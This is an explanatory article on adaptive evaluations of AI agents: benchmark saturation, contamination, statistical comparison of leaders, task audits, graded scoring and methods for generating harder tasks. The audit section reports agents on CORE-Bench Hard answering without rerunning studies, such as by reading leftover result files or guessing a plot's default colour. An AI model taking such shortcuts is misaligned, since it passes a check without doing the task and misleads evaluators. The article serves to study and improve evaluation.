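# Adaptive frontier evaluations: tests that generate harder tasks as AI agents improve

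## What an adaptive evaluation is

An adaptive evaluation is a test whose tasks change based on how the tested systems perform. Examiners have given such tests to people for decades, following a correct answer with a harder question and a wrong answer with an easier one. AI researchers mainly use the idea to keep a test informative as systems improve. An adaptive frontier evaluation sets its tasks at the difficulty where the best current systems begin to fail.

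Most AI tests are instead benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers run each new model on the same set. Benchmarks can quickly become too easy. In 2018, when GLUE tested models on a collection of language-understanding tasks, its creators judged that existing methods could not solve it. Within a year, models scored too well for it to remain a useful test (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, *Dynabench*, 2021).

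### What a score on 100 tasks shows

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming job in many steps, reading files, editing them and running code. A tester might give it 100 fixed tasks, from a one-line bug fix to the redesign of a large program, and count how many it passes.

If an agent passes 5 of 100 tasks, the tester learns little more than that nearly all of them are too hard for it. The five passes may be the easiest tasks or a few lucky runs. The 95 failures all count the same, whether the agent got one line wrong or misread the whole request. A much weaker agent could score at most five points lower.

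A score of 50 leaves room in both directions. When the tester sorts the tasks by difficulty, the passes will mostly sit at the easy end and the failures at the hard end, with a mixed stretch between them. That stretch is the agent's capability frontier: the range of difficulty where it goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. A slightly better agent will pass some tasks there that the old one failed, and the score will move. (The total alone does not locate the frontier, though. An agent facing 50 trivial tasks and 50 hopeless ones also scores 50, and then the set has a hole exactly where the tester needs tasks.)

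If an agent scores 98 out of 100 on a test, a far better agent can score only two points higher, and a rerun might shift the score by that much. The agent also may not be at fault for the two tasks it failed. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that reject working solutions.

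Once the leading agents all score about 98, the set is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems. Under Akhtar and colleagues' definition, the top models must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's apparent ceiling. When only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, since the leaders may all be stuck at, say, 40% because of a shared weakness that a new kind of model will overcome. By their index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, although the index can also be high when the leaders bunch together well below full marks. If the tasks were sound, agents that saturate a set have mastered what it covers, and the tester needs harder tasks only to find out what they can do beyond it.

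A score of 98 can also come from contamination, which means the agent has seen the tasks or their answers, in training or during the test, and may pass by recalling them. Contamination can cause saturation, but fixing it requires unseen tasks, whereas fixing saturation requires harder ones. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones. Only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison is weak, but the result is what one would expect if agents were also getting better.

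### The loop

An adaptive evaluation replaces the single run over 100 tasks with a cycle:

1. Run the agent on a batch of tasks that covers a wide range of difficulty.
2. Estimate from the passes and failures where success falls off.
3. Select existing tasks near that point, or create new ones.
4. Check that they are valid. A valid task is clear and solvable, exercises the intended skill, and has a correct reference answer (the answer or solution against which the grader judges a response).
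5. Run the agent on the tasks that survive, and go back to step 2.

The tester might notice that both of the failures by the coding agent that passed 98 tasks involved changes across several files. She writes 30 more such tasks, has a second programmer solve each one, and throws out six whose tests reject good solutions. If the agent then passes 11 of the remaining 24, she learns more about its limits than she would by running the original 100 again.

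An adaptive evaluation stays near the frontier because a result the tester could have predicted adds no information. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses a simple statistical model in which an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The procedure picks the task that should most improve the current estimate of the agent's ability, which for pass-or-fail tasks in this model is the one where the chance of passing is closest to 50%.

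Step 4 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. An adaptive tester has to check every new batch of tasks, while the maker of a fixed benchmark can check the tasks once. Agents fail impossible tasks just as they fail very hard ones, so a loop that searches for failures will collect broken tasks along with hard ones unless someone removes them.

### Three ways to adapt

The next task can come from a fixed pool, from someone who writes it when it is needed, or from a rival model's moves.

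Picking from a pool is the oldest method. *Introduction to CAT*, a guide from IACAT, the professional association for computerized adaptive testing, traces it to Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test, in which a psychologist chose where in a bank of questions to start and which set to ask next. This required one examiner per candidate, so the method was used only on a small scale until computers could choose the questions. *A narrative review of adaptive testing and its application to medical education* credits Frederick Lord with a first set of rules for this in 1968. The US Department of Defense began work on an adaptive version of its recruitment test in 1979 and introduced it at all its main processing stations in 1996 and 1997. The ASVAB program, which runs the test, describes it as the first large adaptive test battery with high stakes.

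Candidates in such a test see different questions, so their raw counts of correct answers can't be compared. *Adaptive Testing* explains that item response theory, a family of statistical models, puts results from different sets of questions on a common scale. Researchers now use the same method to test language models. In *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, which uses medical questions, each model starts with a random question and then gets the most informative one next. The test stops once the error of the model's estimated ability is small enough or the model reaches a maximum number of questions. This method needs fewer questions, but it can't make a test harder than the hardest question in its pool. For the agent that passed 98 of 100 tasks, adaptive selection from those tasks would only reach the two failures sooner.

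Dynabench had people write new examples to fool the best current models. One of its tasks was natural language inference, where the model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. In each round, a writer received a passage and a target label and tried to write a statement that the model would mislabel. The model answered immediately, and other people then verified the examples that had fooled it. For the next round, the organizers used a stronger model, trained partly on the writers' examples. Models that scored above 90% on older inference datasets scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds. Across the four initial tasks, which also included question answering, sentiment and hate speech, verified model errors made up between 33% and 44% of all examples. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing those rates between tasks, since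 the interfaces and the models differed.

An obvious objection is that scores on a test that keeps changing can't be compared. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine-translation researchers already accept that a score on the 2014 test set is not comparable with one on the 2016 set, and they advise running models on all past rounds along with good static tests. The advice is sensible, but they more or less concede the objection for anyone who wants to track progress over years. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) also warns that the examples depend on which model was in the loop, that they may overweight rare events, and that writers may dwell on a handful of that model's quirks. Using several different models in the loop, as Kiela and colleagues suggest, should reduce these problems but not remove them.

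Human writers also get expensive as models improve. In the later rounds of the inference dataset that Dynabench built on, crowd workers' verified success rate fell below one in ten. An example in that dataset cost about a dollar to create and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents in two older datasets.

When models compete against each other, nobody has to write the tasks. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had language models play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven anonymous players talk in private, make public pitches and vote someone out, repeating this for five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. The game gets harder as the opponents get better, and there is no fixed answer key to memorize. But it measures skill only relative to the other players. Over 999 games among 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated skill of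 5.64, against 3.10 for GPT-5.2, which means GPT-5.5 should win about 64% of their head-to-head contests. These figures don't measure what either model can do outside the game. Murphy grants that the ranking could still saturate if the leaders stopped improving and just traded wins. The ranking may also depend on who else is playing, since voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own provider.

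### Evaluation and curriculum

A generator of suitably difficult tasks can be used both for a training curriculum, which is a sequence of tasks meant to improve the agent, and for an evaluation, which is meant to measure it.

The best-known early example was built for teaching. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, worked in the field of open-ended algorithms, which try to go on producing new and more complex things without a fixed goal. POET creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains the walkers at the same time. It starts with flat ground and an untrained neural network, and then repeats three operations:

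- It alters courses whose own walker already scores at least 200, for instance by widening a gap or raising a stump. A new course gets in only if the score on it lies between 50 and 300, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial, and the more novel courses have priority.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It tries walkers out on one another's courses, and a newcomer that does better takes over.

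A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of 230 or more. POET's walkers solved courses where training from scratch failed. On three of those courses, its best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6.

POET's process closely resembles the loop above, but the walker changes from round to round because the purpose is to improve it. POET produces better walkers without measuring them on a common scale. An evaluation keeps the agent fixed, including its harness (the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it through a task), and changes the tasks until it finds the frontier. A curriculum can drop a task from which the agent cannot yet learn, but an evaluation needs some tasks beyond the agent's reach to find the upper edge of the frontier. It also needs evidence from another source that those tasks can be solved. In POET, the walker provides that evidence by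 finishing the course.

Dynabench's organizers wanted data for both training and testing. In the hate-speech project, they ran four rounds and retrained the model after each one on everything the writers had entered so far. This is legitimate as long as each round's score comes from examples the model has not trained on. Once the model trains on those examples, they are contaminated for that model. To see whether the gains carried over, the team also ran its models on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests, where the final model reached 94%. HateCheck served as a held-out set, which is a set of tasks kept apart from the adaptive process and used to check its results.

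### What language models added

POET could vary only five properties of the ground, each up to a preset maximum. It could never have produced a different kind of task, such as a question about contract law, and its walkers could not have attempted one. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up paper, acknowledged that the original still struggled to balance creativity against optimization. Dynabench had more variety, but a person had to think up the examples.

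Language models loosened both limits. They can attempt nearly any task that someone can put into words, and they can also write tasks and the code to score them. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one model to invent tasks for another. The model that writes, checks or grades tasks is called the evaluator model, and the one that attempts them is the subject model. The evaluator writes a family of related tasks as a short program, adjusts the difficulty based on how easily the subject solves them, and discards ideas too similar to earlier ones. With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, from puzzles to legal texts, at roughly ten cents each.

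People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also mostly agreed with the automatic grading, but less so on the tasks they rated very difficult. This matters because a frontier evaluation most needs reliable grading on hard tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that models could also learn from tasks generated this way, so here too we have to distinguish a curriculum from an evaluation.

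### Assigned tasks and chosen tasks

In all of these systems, something other than the agent under test decides what it will attempt. Even in POET, the algorithm picks the courses for the walkers. The resulting scores measure performance on assigned tasks. A tester can observe task choice, an agent's selection of what to attempt, only by offering the agent a choice. For example, a home cook may make a fine soufflé whenever guests ask for one but make pasta whenever she chooses the menu, while her friend attempts a soufflé every weekend and usually fails. Someone who tasted only the soufflés they made on request could tell which cook was better at making them, but not what either would choose to cook.

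## Deciding whether a test needs harder tasks

Harder tasks take a lot of work to write and check, so when the leading agents get similar scores, testers should first look for explanations that are easier to investigate. The test may have too few tasks to tell the agents apart, some tasks may be broken, or the scoring rule may hide real differences. Testers can check most of this with results they already have.

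### Comparing the gap with sampling error

Suppose two agents take the same 100 tasks, and one passes 94 while the other passes 96. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a score s on n tasks, it is √(s(1−s)/n), which gives 2.4 points for the first agent and 2.0 for the second. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2.4² + 2.0²), or about 3 points. People usually take a gap seriously only if it is at least two standard errors, and this 2-point gap is less than one. The tester would need roughly 900 tasks for a 2-point gap to reach that threshold.

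But the runs aren't independent, because both agents took the same tasks. A task that both pass or both fail gives no evidence about which agent is better. The tester should therefore subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task and compute the standard error of the average difference. If the four tasks that the better agent failed are among the six that the other one failed, the agents disagree on only two tasks, and the standard error falls to 1.4 points. If they have no failures in common, they disagree on ten tasks, and it stays at about 3. The more failures the agents share, the more pairing helps. Even in the first case, though, all the evidence for the better agent comes from two tasks, and if the agents were equally good, both tasks would still favor the same agent half the time.

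Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, used paired tests to sort agents on public leaderboards into tiers. They went down each ranking and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighboring agents in the ranking was 1.4 points. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work in a command line, also formed one tier.

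The top agents on SWE-bench Verified still had tasks left to solve. In April 2026, each of the top ten solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, and September's top ten together solved 91%. More tasks of the same difficulty, or repeated runs, might distinguish such agents as well as harder tasks would.

The saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues applied to 60 benchmarks also divides a gap by its standard error, in this case the gap between the first and fifth models' scores. The index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. It equals 1 when the top five models tie exactly and approaches 0 as they spread out, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. However, the standard error uses √n in place of n, the number of tasks, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the comparison, so a test with 100 tasks is treated as if it had 10. If the first and fifth models scored 96%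 and 94% on that test, the index would be 0.96, compared with 0.66 if all 100 tasks were counted.

When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order changed little. The index is therefore useful for comparing benchmarks, but a tester judging a single test would do better with an ordinary paired comparison.

### Auditing the tasks

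Two thirds of those 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong labels, ambiguous questions or leaked data. The best worked example of an audit is the one of CORE-Bench Hard in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code, data and README file of a published study. The agent has to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. An agent submitted by the researcher Nicholas Carlini had come close to full marks on the benchmark's 45 tasks, after he corrected a few grading errors by hand.

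Nadgir and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious steps in the logs of the top agents. They then read the logs of every failed task and every flagged one themselves. They found errors in 15 tasks:

- Seven had grading errors. In one, the reference answer was a rounded value from a figure, and the grader rejected the unrounded value from the program's output.
- Four were unsolvable, for instance because a dataset was no longer online.
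- Three had unclear or mistaken questions.
- One asked for the highest value on an axis and had the lowest as its reference answer.

They also found 20 tasks, four of them among those 15, where an agent could get the answer without rerunning the study. Often it could read the result from a file left over from an earlier run. The answer to one question was the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default color order. Altogether, 31 of the 45 tasks needed editing or removal. Errors lower scores and shortcuts raise them, so the total can look reasonable when a test has both.

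An audit goes out of date as agents improve. Weaker agents had not exposed these faults because they usually got stuck, often on conflicts between software versions, before they could reach a bad grader or find a shortcut. One task had given the same answer on three runs during construction, and the researchers did not discover that its answer could vary until several agents had failed it without any visible mistake.

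The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, including ten new ones. It was still saturated, with one agent passing all 39 tasks and several others passing 38. The corrections made the scores more trustworthy, but the test still could not rank the agents.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether the high scores would carry over to other fields, using 19 out-of-distribution tasks, meaning tasks that differ in a known way from the original ones. Most came from engineering and physics, while the original set covered computer science, medicine and the social sciences. All 12 agents scored at least 84%, and two scored 100%. This is good evidence against a collapse outside the original fields, but it can't rule out a modest drop, since two tasks account for more than 10 percentage points. In their last round of checks, they looked for errors only in tasks that agents had failed, which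 can remove faults that lower scores but not faults that raise them.

Repairing the tests helped more on SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues used stricter tests from another team to recheck solutions that had passed. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passes, while adjacent agents on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. After the correction, the group tied for first among the top 30 shrank from 23 agents to five. The correction also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs whose scores had differed. But deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order within the tied groups still means very little.

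### Scoring more than pass or fail

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The grader measures how long the new query takes, checks that the time is below a threshold, and discards the measurement. An agent whose query barely gets under the threshold scores the same as one whose query is ten times faster.

Dong and colleagues propose keeping the pass/fail check and then scoring the quantity behind it:

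s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't. J is the measured quantity, J_base is its value for a weak baseline, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference, such as an expert's solution. This is called a clipped log-ratio because it compares two ratios on a logarithmic scale and limits the result to between 0 and 3.

If a program runs in 80 seconds at baseline and 40 seconds after an expert improves it, an agent that gets it down to 60 seconds scores about 0.4. A time of 40 seconds scores 1, 20 seconds scores 2, and 10 seconds scores 3. A time of 5 seconds would score 4 without the limit. If the test only checked whether agents matched the expert, the 60-second result would fail and the others would all pass equally.

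The logarithm gives every halving of the runtime the same credit. Dong and colleagues derive it as the only continuous function that makes the score independent of the unit of measurement and lets the credit for successive improvements add up. The limit of 3 keeps the score from becoming huge on tasks where the reference barely beats the baseline, which makes the denominator tiny. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speedups, the expert sped up one program by a factor of only 1.001, and without the limit that task would have made up a third of the total score.

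Dong and colleagues tried the method on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with continuous scores. The official scoring splits the top ten models into three tiers. When they regraded the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one tier, although nearly half of all runs beat that contestant. Scoring with the clipped log-ratio restored the three tiers, though with 40 tasks Dong and colleagues are confident of only two. Partial credit that stopped at the human's level did not help.

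They also tested the usual remedy, a higher bar, by requiring models to match the contest winner. The top ten models released after 2025 had tied under the lower bar, which was tuned to separate the earlier models. The higher bar split those ten into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every task. The experiment only raised the bar on the same tasks, while a real new version would also add new tasks.

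The gains were smaller elsewhere. The table shows how many tiers there were among the top ten models, or among all seven on SWE-fficiency. AlgoTune measures speedups of numerical programs, and MLE-bench uses data-science competitions.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers under pass/fail | Tiers under the clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
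| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

Graded scoring helped where pass/fail had stopped separating the leaders, and on MLE-bench, where pass/fail still worked, it made the ranking slightly coarser.

For Terminal-Bench, Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks, changing the tests only to print the measured quantity. They gave four models three attempts at each task, for about $115 in total. Pass/fail could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a portfolio optimization task, all their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. The evidence for an overall ranking was weaker. The graded results separated one more pair of models than pass/fail did, and that difference disappeared when they counted only passing runs.

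Many tasks have no measurement behind the pass or fail result. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a measurement with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples of 20 to 30 from three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. If a task has one correct end state, the tester can't give an agent more credit than a pass.

She can still compare the agents' token use and cost. Among the leaders tied on Terminal-Bench, the median number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per run differed by a factor of 7.3. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex matched one version of GPT-5.4 at 97.4% and cost about 60% less. Dong and colleagues advise reporting cost separately, since a combined score on ALE-Bench mostly ranked the models by cost.

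A saturated test can also prompt a different kind of study. Nadgir and colleagues had five members of their own team try to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. They took 2.11 times as long without one. The study is small and its participants were hardly neutral, but it measured how much time an agent saves a researcher, which harder CORE-Bench tasks would not have shown.

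### How long hand-made tests last

Sometimes the tasks really have become too easy. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, 42.9% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years showed high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors when they analyzed all the factors together. (Larger tests were less saturated, which is partly built in, because size enters the index.)

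Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One of Akhtar and colleagues' examples was ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that people find easy. But by July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, and agents beat it faster. It puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level is scored by dividing the human's number of actions by the agent's and squaring the result, with a maximum of 1. An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%, so an agent can complete some levels and still have a very low score.

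Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when ARC-AGI-3 launched, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) gives 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On September 3, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had previewed an early version of the test in the summer of 2025, and the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in less time than passed between that preview and the launch.

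The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every provider's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already reported that these features raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. A tester who compared 0.50% with 99.9% would be counting the change of harness as progress by the models.

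Some of the rise may also reflect practice on this type of puzzle. Opus 5 was the first leading model whose developers could have known the format in advance, and The Decoder notes that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. When a Witness game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. This is a reason to check a sudden jump against a test that developers haven't seen, though it doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the original test's tasks.

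With the second harness, scores on ARC-AGI-3 are close to the maximum. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who finished, and ARC Prize could raise the maximum score to credit this. But that would not measure how well an agent handles open-ended problems, because every game has fixed rules and a fixed goal. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation instead.

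Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a private set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, have also risen towards the maximum. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an early run in which OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems across all tiers of FrontierMath and removed 12. Scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar, according to Digital Applied (2026), which put the Tier 4 leader at about 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%.

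Part of the rise from 13% may come from the correction, because GPT-5 Pro got that score before it was made. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI held out the other 20, which included five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved across two runs. A score of 98% would mean almost no failures in the held-out set either.

### Choosing between repair, rescoring and harder tasks

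A tester can work through the options in this order:

1. If the gap between the leaders is clearly larger than its paired standard error, keep the test.
2. Otherwise, read every task that a leading agent failed and a sample of those it passed. If faulty tasks could account for the gap, repair them and score the agents again.
3. If the agents still tie, and their valid solutions differ in a quantity that users care about, score that quantity and leave room above the reference.
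4. If the agents still fail a fair number of sound tasks, add more tasks of similar difficulty or repeat the runs.
5. If they pass nearly all the sound tasks, and finer scoring would not answer the question the test was meant to answer, write harder ones.

For the two agents that scored 94 and 96, the second step means reading at most ten failed tasks, plus the sample of passes. If eight of the ten are broken, the agents have nearly mastered the set, and the tester can move on to harder tasks. If all ten are sound, she can use them as examples of what those harder tasks might look like.

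## Making harder tasks out of existing ones

Testers can derive harder tasks from existing ones, called seed tasks. A derived task usually keeps the seed's format and grader, so testers have less to check than when a model invents a task from scratch.

But a derived task can lower scores without being harder in the way she wants. Suppose the seed asks a coding agent to rename a function that three files use. Each of these changes would make more agents fail:

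| Change to the seed | What the agent now faces | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Some files assemble the function's name while the program runs, so a text search misses them | Deeper reasoning | The method that solved the seed fails, even with plenty of time |
| 150 files use the function | A longer task | More time removes the failures, or the pass rate is what repeating the seed would predict |
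| The request only asks for "consistent naming" | A vaguer task | Capable solvers who see only the request reach different results |
| The grader expects a name that the request never gives | A broken task | A separately written solution fails the grader |

If an agent gets three files right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 150 files in the longer task right 36% of the time (0.98^50). A drop from 98% to 36% would then reveal no new weakness. Long tasks may still be worth testing, since users have long jobs, but testers should know that they are measuring the effect of length.

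### Turning up a parameter

The most constrained method changes a number in the program that generates the tasks. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, test whether language models can read, repair and write the weights of other neural networks, which are the numbers a network learns in training. A difficulty level L sets the size of a task by the rule

v(L) = v0 × g^L

where v0 is a starting value and g is the growth factor. In one task, the agent must find neurons that can never become active, so that it can remove them safely. It has to trace the network through 3 hidden layers at level 1 and 9 layers at level 2, so g is 3 and v0 is 1. Level 3 would need 27 layers, but the generator stops at 24. The exponential growth is supposed to keep the test from saturating, and in this task it runs into the cap at the third level.

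Marasini and colleagues ran every agent at the default level, so they have no results showing that the higher levels are harder. An agent that writes a program to trace 3 layers might run the same loop over 24. (It might also fail, because estimates of what a neuron can do tend to get looser with each layer.)

A higher level also needs its own evidence that the task is solvable. At the default level, Marasini and colleagues required a reference solution that scores at least 0.5 out of 1 and beats a simple baseline by at least 0.2, and 39 of the 42 tasks met this standard. For half of the tasks, the reference solution used only what the agent may use. For the rest, it needed extra access, for example to fit the weights to sample data, so it shows that a solution exists but not that the agent could find it.

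*Agentick* (Berseth et al., 2026) tested whether its higher difficulty levels are harder for real agents. It has 37 kinds of grid puzzle, each with four levels. In one, the agent collects colored keys to open matching doors, and the higher levels have larger grids, more doors and more backtracking. Four agents each played 25 generated layouts of every puzzle at every level, or 925 games per agent per level. The table gives the percentage of games they solved, averaged so that each of six skill categories counts equally.

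| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4 | 33.2 | 22.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.5 | 25.9 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 250,000 example moves | 64.7 | 46.7 | 36.9 | 30.3 |
| Networks trained from scratch by trial and error | 60.6 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 10.4 |

All four agents did worse at each successive level, as intended. The evidence is weakest for the step from hard to expert, where Qwen3.5-4B's score fell by only 1.2 points. That drop is smaller than its standard error, so the two levels may be equally hard for this agent. A few of the 37 puzzles could also have levels in the wrong order, which the averages would not show.

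Testing such different kinds of agents helps, because changing a parameter can hurt one kind more than another. The networks trained from scratch beat GPT-5 mini by 11 points on easy puzzles but scored below it at every higher level. The harness has to stay fixed during such a comparison, because it also affects scores. When Berseth and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-4B to reason before each move, its overall score rose from 0.023 to 0.228, on a scale where random play scores 0 and Agentick's solver programs score 1.

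Those solver programs also help rule out broken puzzles. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded on five of the reasoning puzzles, such as coloring a graph so that no neighbors match. Berseth and colleagues wrote a solver for every puzzle and report high success rates for these solvers, so the puzzles that the language models failed were probably solvable.

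The results don't separate the effect of deeper reasoning from that of longer tasks, because each level raises several parameters at once. In the puzzle with keys and doors, a larger grid mostly means more walking, while an extra door means more planning. A tester could separate the two effects by enlarging the grid while keeping the number of doors fixed, then adding doors while keeping the grid size fixed. Even then, the puzzles can only get harder in ways their designer built in, as with POET's obstacle courses.

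### Starting from a new solution

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BenchEvolver*, change the problem itself. Their seeds come mainly from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems on which leading models average over 90%. Each problem has a statement, a reference solution and hidden tests. A generator would normally write a new statement and then look for a solution to it. BenchEvolver works in the opposite direction:

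1. A model alters the reference solution so that it needs a different algorithm, and explains why the old solution would no longer work.
2. The model writes a problem statement to fit the new code. It also writes a program that generates test inputs, from small to very large. Running the new solution on these inputs gives the expected outputs.
3. The pipeline cross-checks the result. From the statement alone, a model writes a brute-force solver, which tries every possibility and is therefore slow but simple. Another solver, which also sees only the statement, works out the answers to the public examples. If these answers and the reference solution disagree, the pipeline tries to repair whichever part is at fault, and drops the problem after three failed repairs. The brute-force solver also runs on those hidden tests that it can finish in time.
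4. A panel of target models attempts the problem, four times each. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every hidden test. The pipeline keeps the problem if the pass rate puts it at least one difficulty level above the seed, and if a model acting as judge finds no artificial difficulty, such as obscure edge cases.

An accepted problem can then become the parent of the next one. The pipeline also records which changes worked and which failed, and gives the model this record before its next attempt.

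In one seed task, the solver is given a list of numbers and must count how many other lists have the same differences between neighbors and stay within certain bounds. Every such list is the original with the same constant added to each number. Each bound allows one range of constants, so the solver only has to find where the ranges overlap.

The altered solution replaces differences with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. The new lists still depend on a single unknown, x, but the values that a bound allows may no longer form one range. For example, x XOR 4 lies between 1 and 4 when x is 0, 5, 6 or 7, but not when x is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Finding where the ranges overlap no longer solves the problem, so the solver has to work through x one binary digit at a time. Target models solved the seed in 8 of 8 attempts and the new problem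 in 4 of 8, according to Wu and colleagues' project page. The new problem is a good example of deeper reasoning because it reads much like the old one, but the old method fails.

Starting from the solution produced more problems and fewer bad ones. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini evolve 65 seeds twice, once with the full method and once with a version that wrote the problem statement first. The full method got at least one accepted problem from 45 seeds, and the statement-first version from 29. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged 97.7% of the full method's accepted problems valid, compared with 79.3% for the statement-first version. If those judgments are right, about a fifth of the accepted statement-first problems were faulty despite passing the filters. The full method's best validity rate was 97.7%, and it fell to 89.9% when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the problems.

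For a larger set, Wu and colleagues evolved seed problems rated medium or hard in LiveCodeBench and tested eight models on the evolved problems. The average pass rate fell from 96.5% on the seeds to 69.6% on the evolved problems for the medium set, and from 87.0% to 45.7% for the hard set. The table shows how five of the models did on the hard seeds, the problems evolved from them, and LiveCodeBench-Plus, a benchmark Wu and colleagues built from the best evolved problems.

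| Model | Hard seeds | Evolved from hard seeds | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 49.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.4% | 58.6% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.7% | 23.2% | 27.5% |

Part of this fall comes from selection, since the pipeline kept only problems that its target models failed more often. For the hard seeds, the target models were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their pass rates fell by an average of 42 points, compared with 41 for the other six models. So the new problems are also harder for models that weren't used to select them, although this kind of selection can still bias a ranking.

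Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 43% of its attempts at these problems, even though it also wrote them. Writing a problem from its solution can be easier than solving it, just as multiplying two large primes is far easier than recovering them from their product.

Some of the failures may have come from length. Each request had a limit of 10 minutes, and the GPT models ran at medium reasoning effort. Rerunning the failed attempts with a larger budget would show how many were just too slow.

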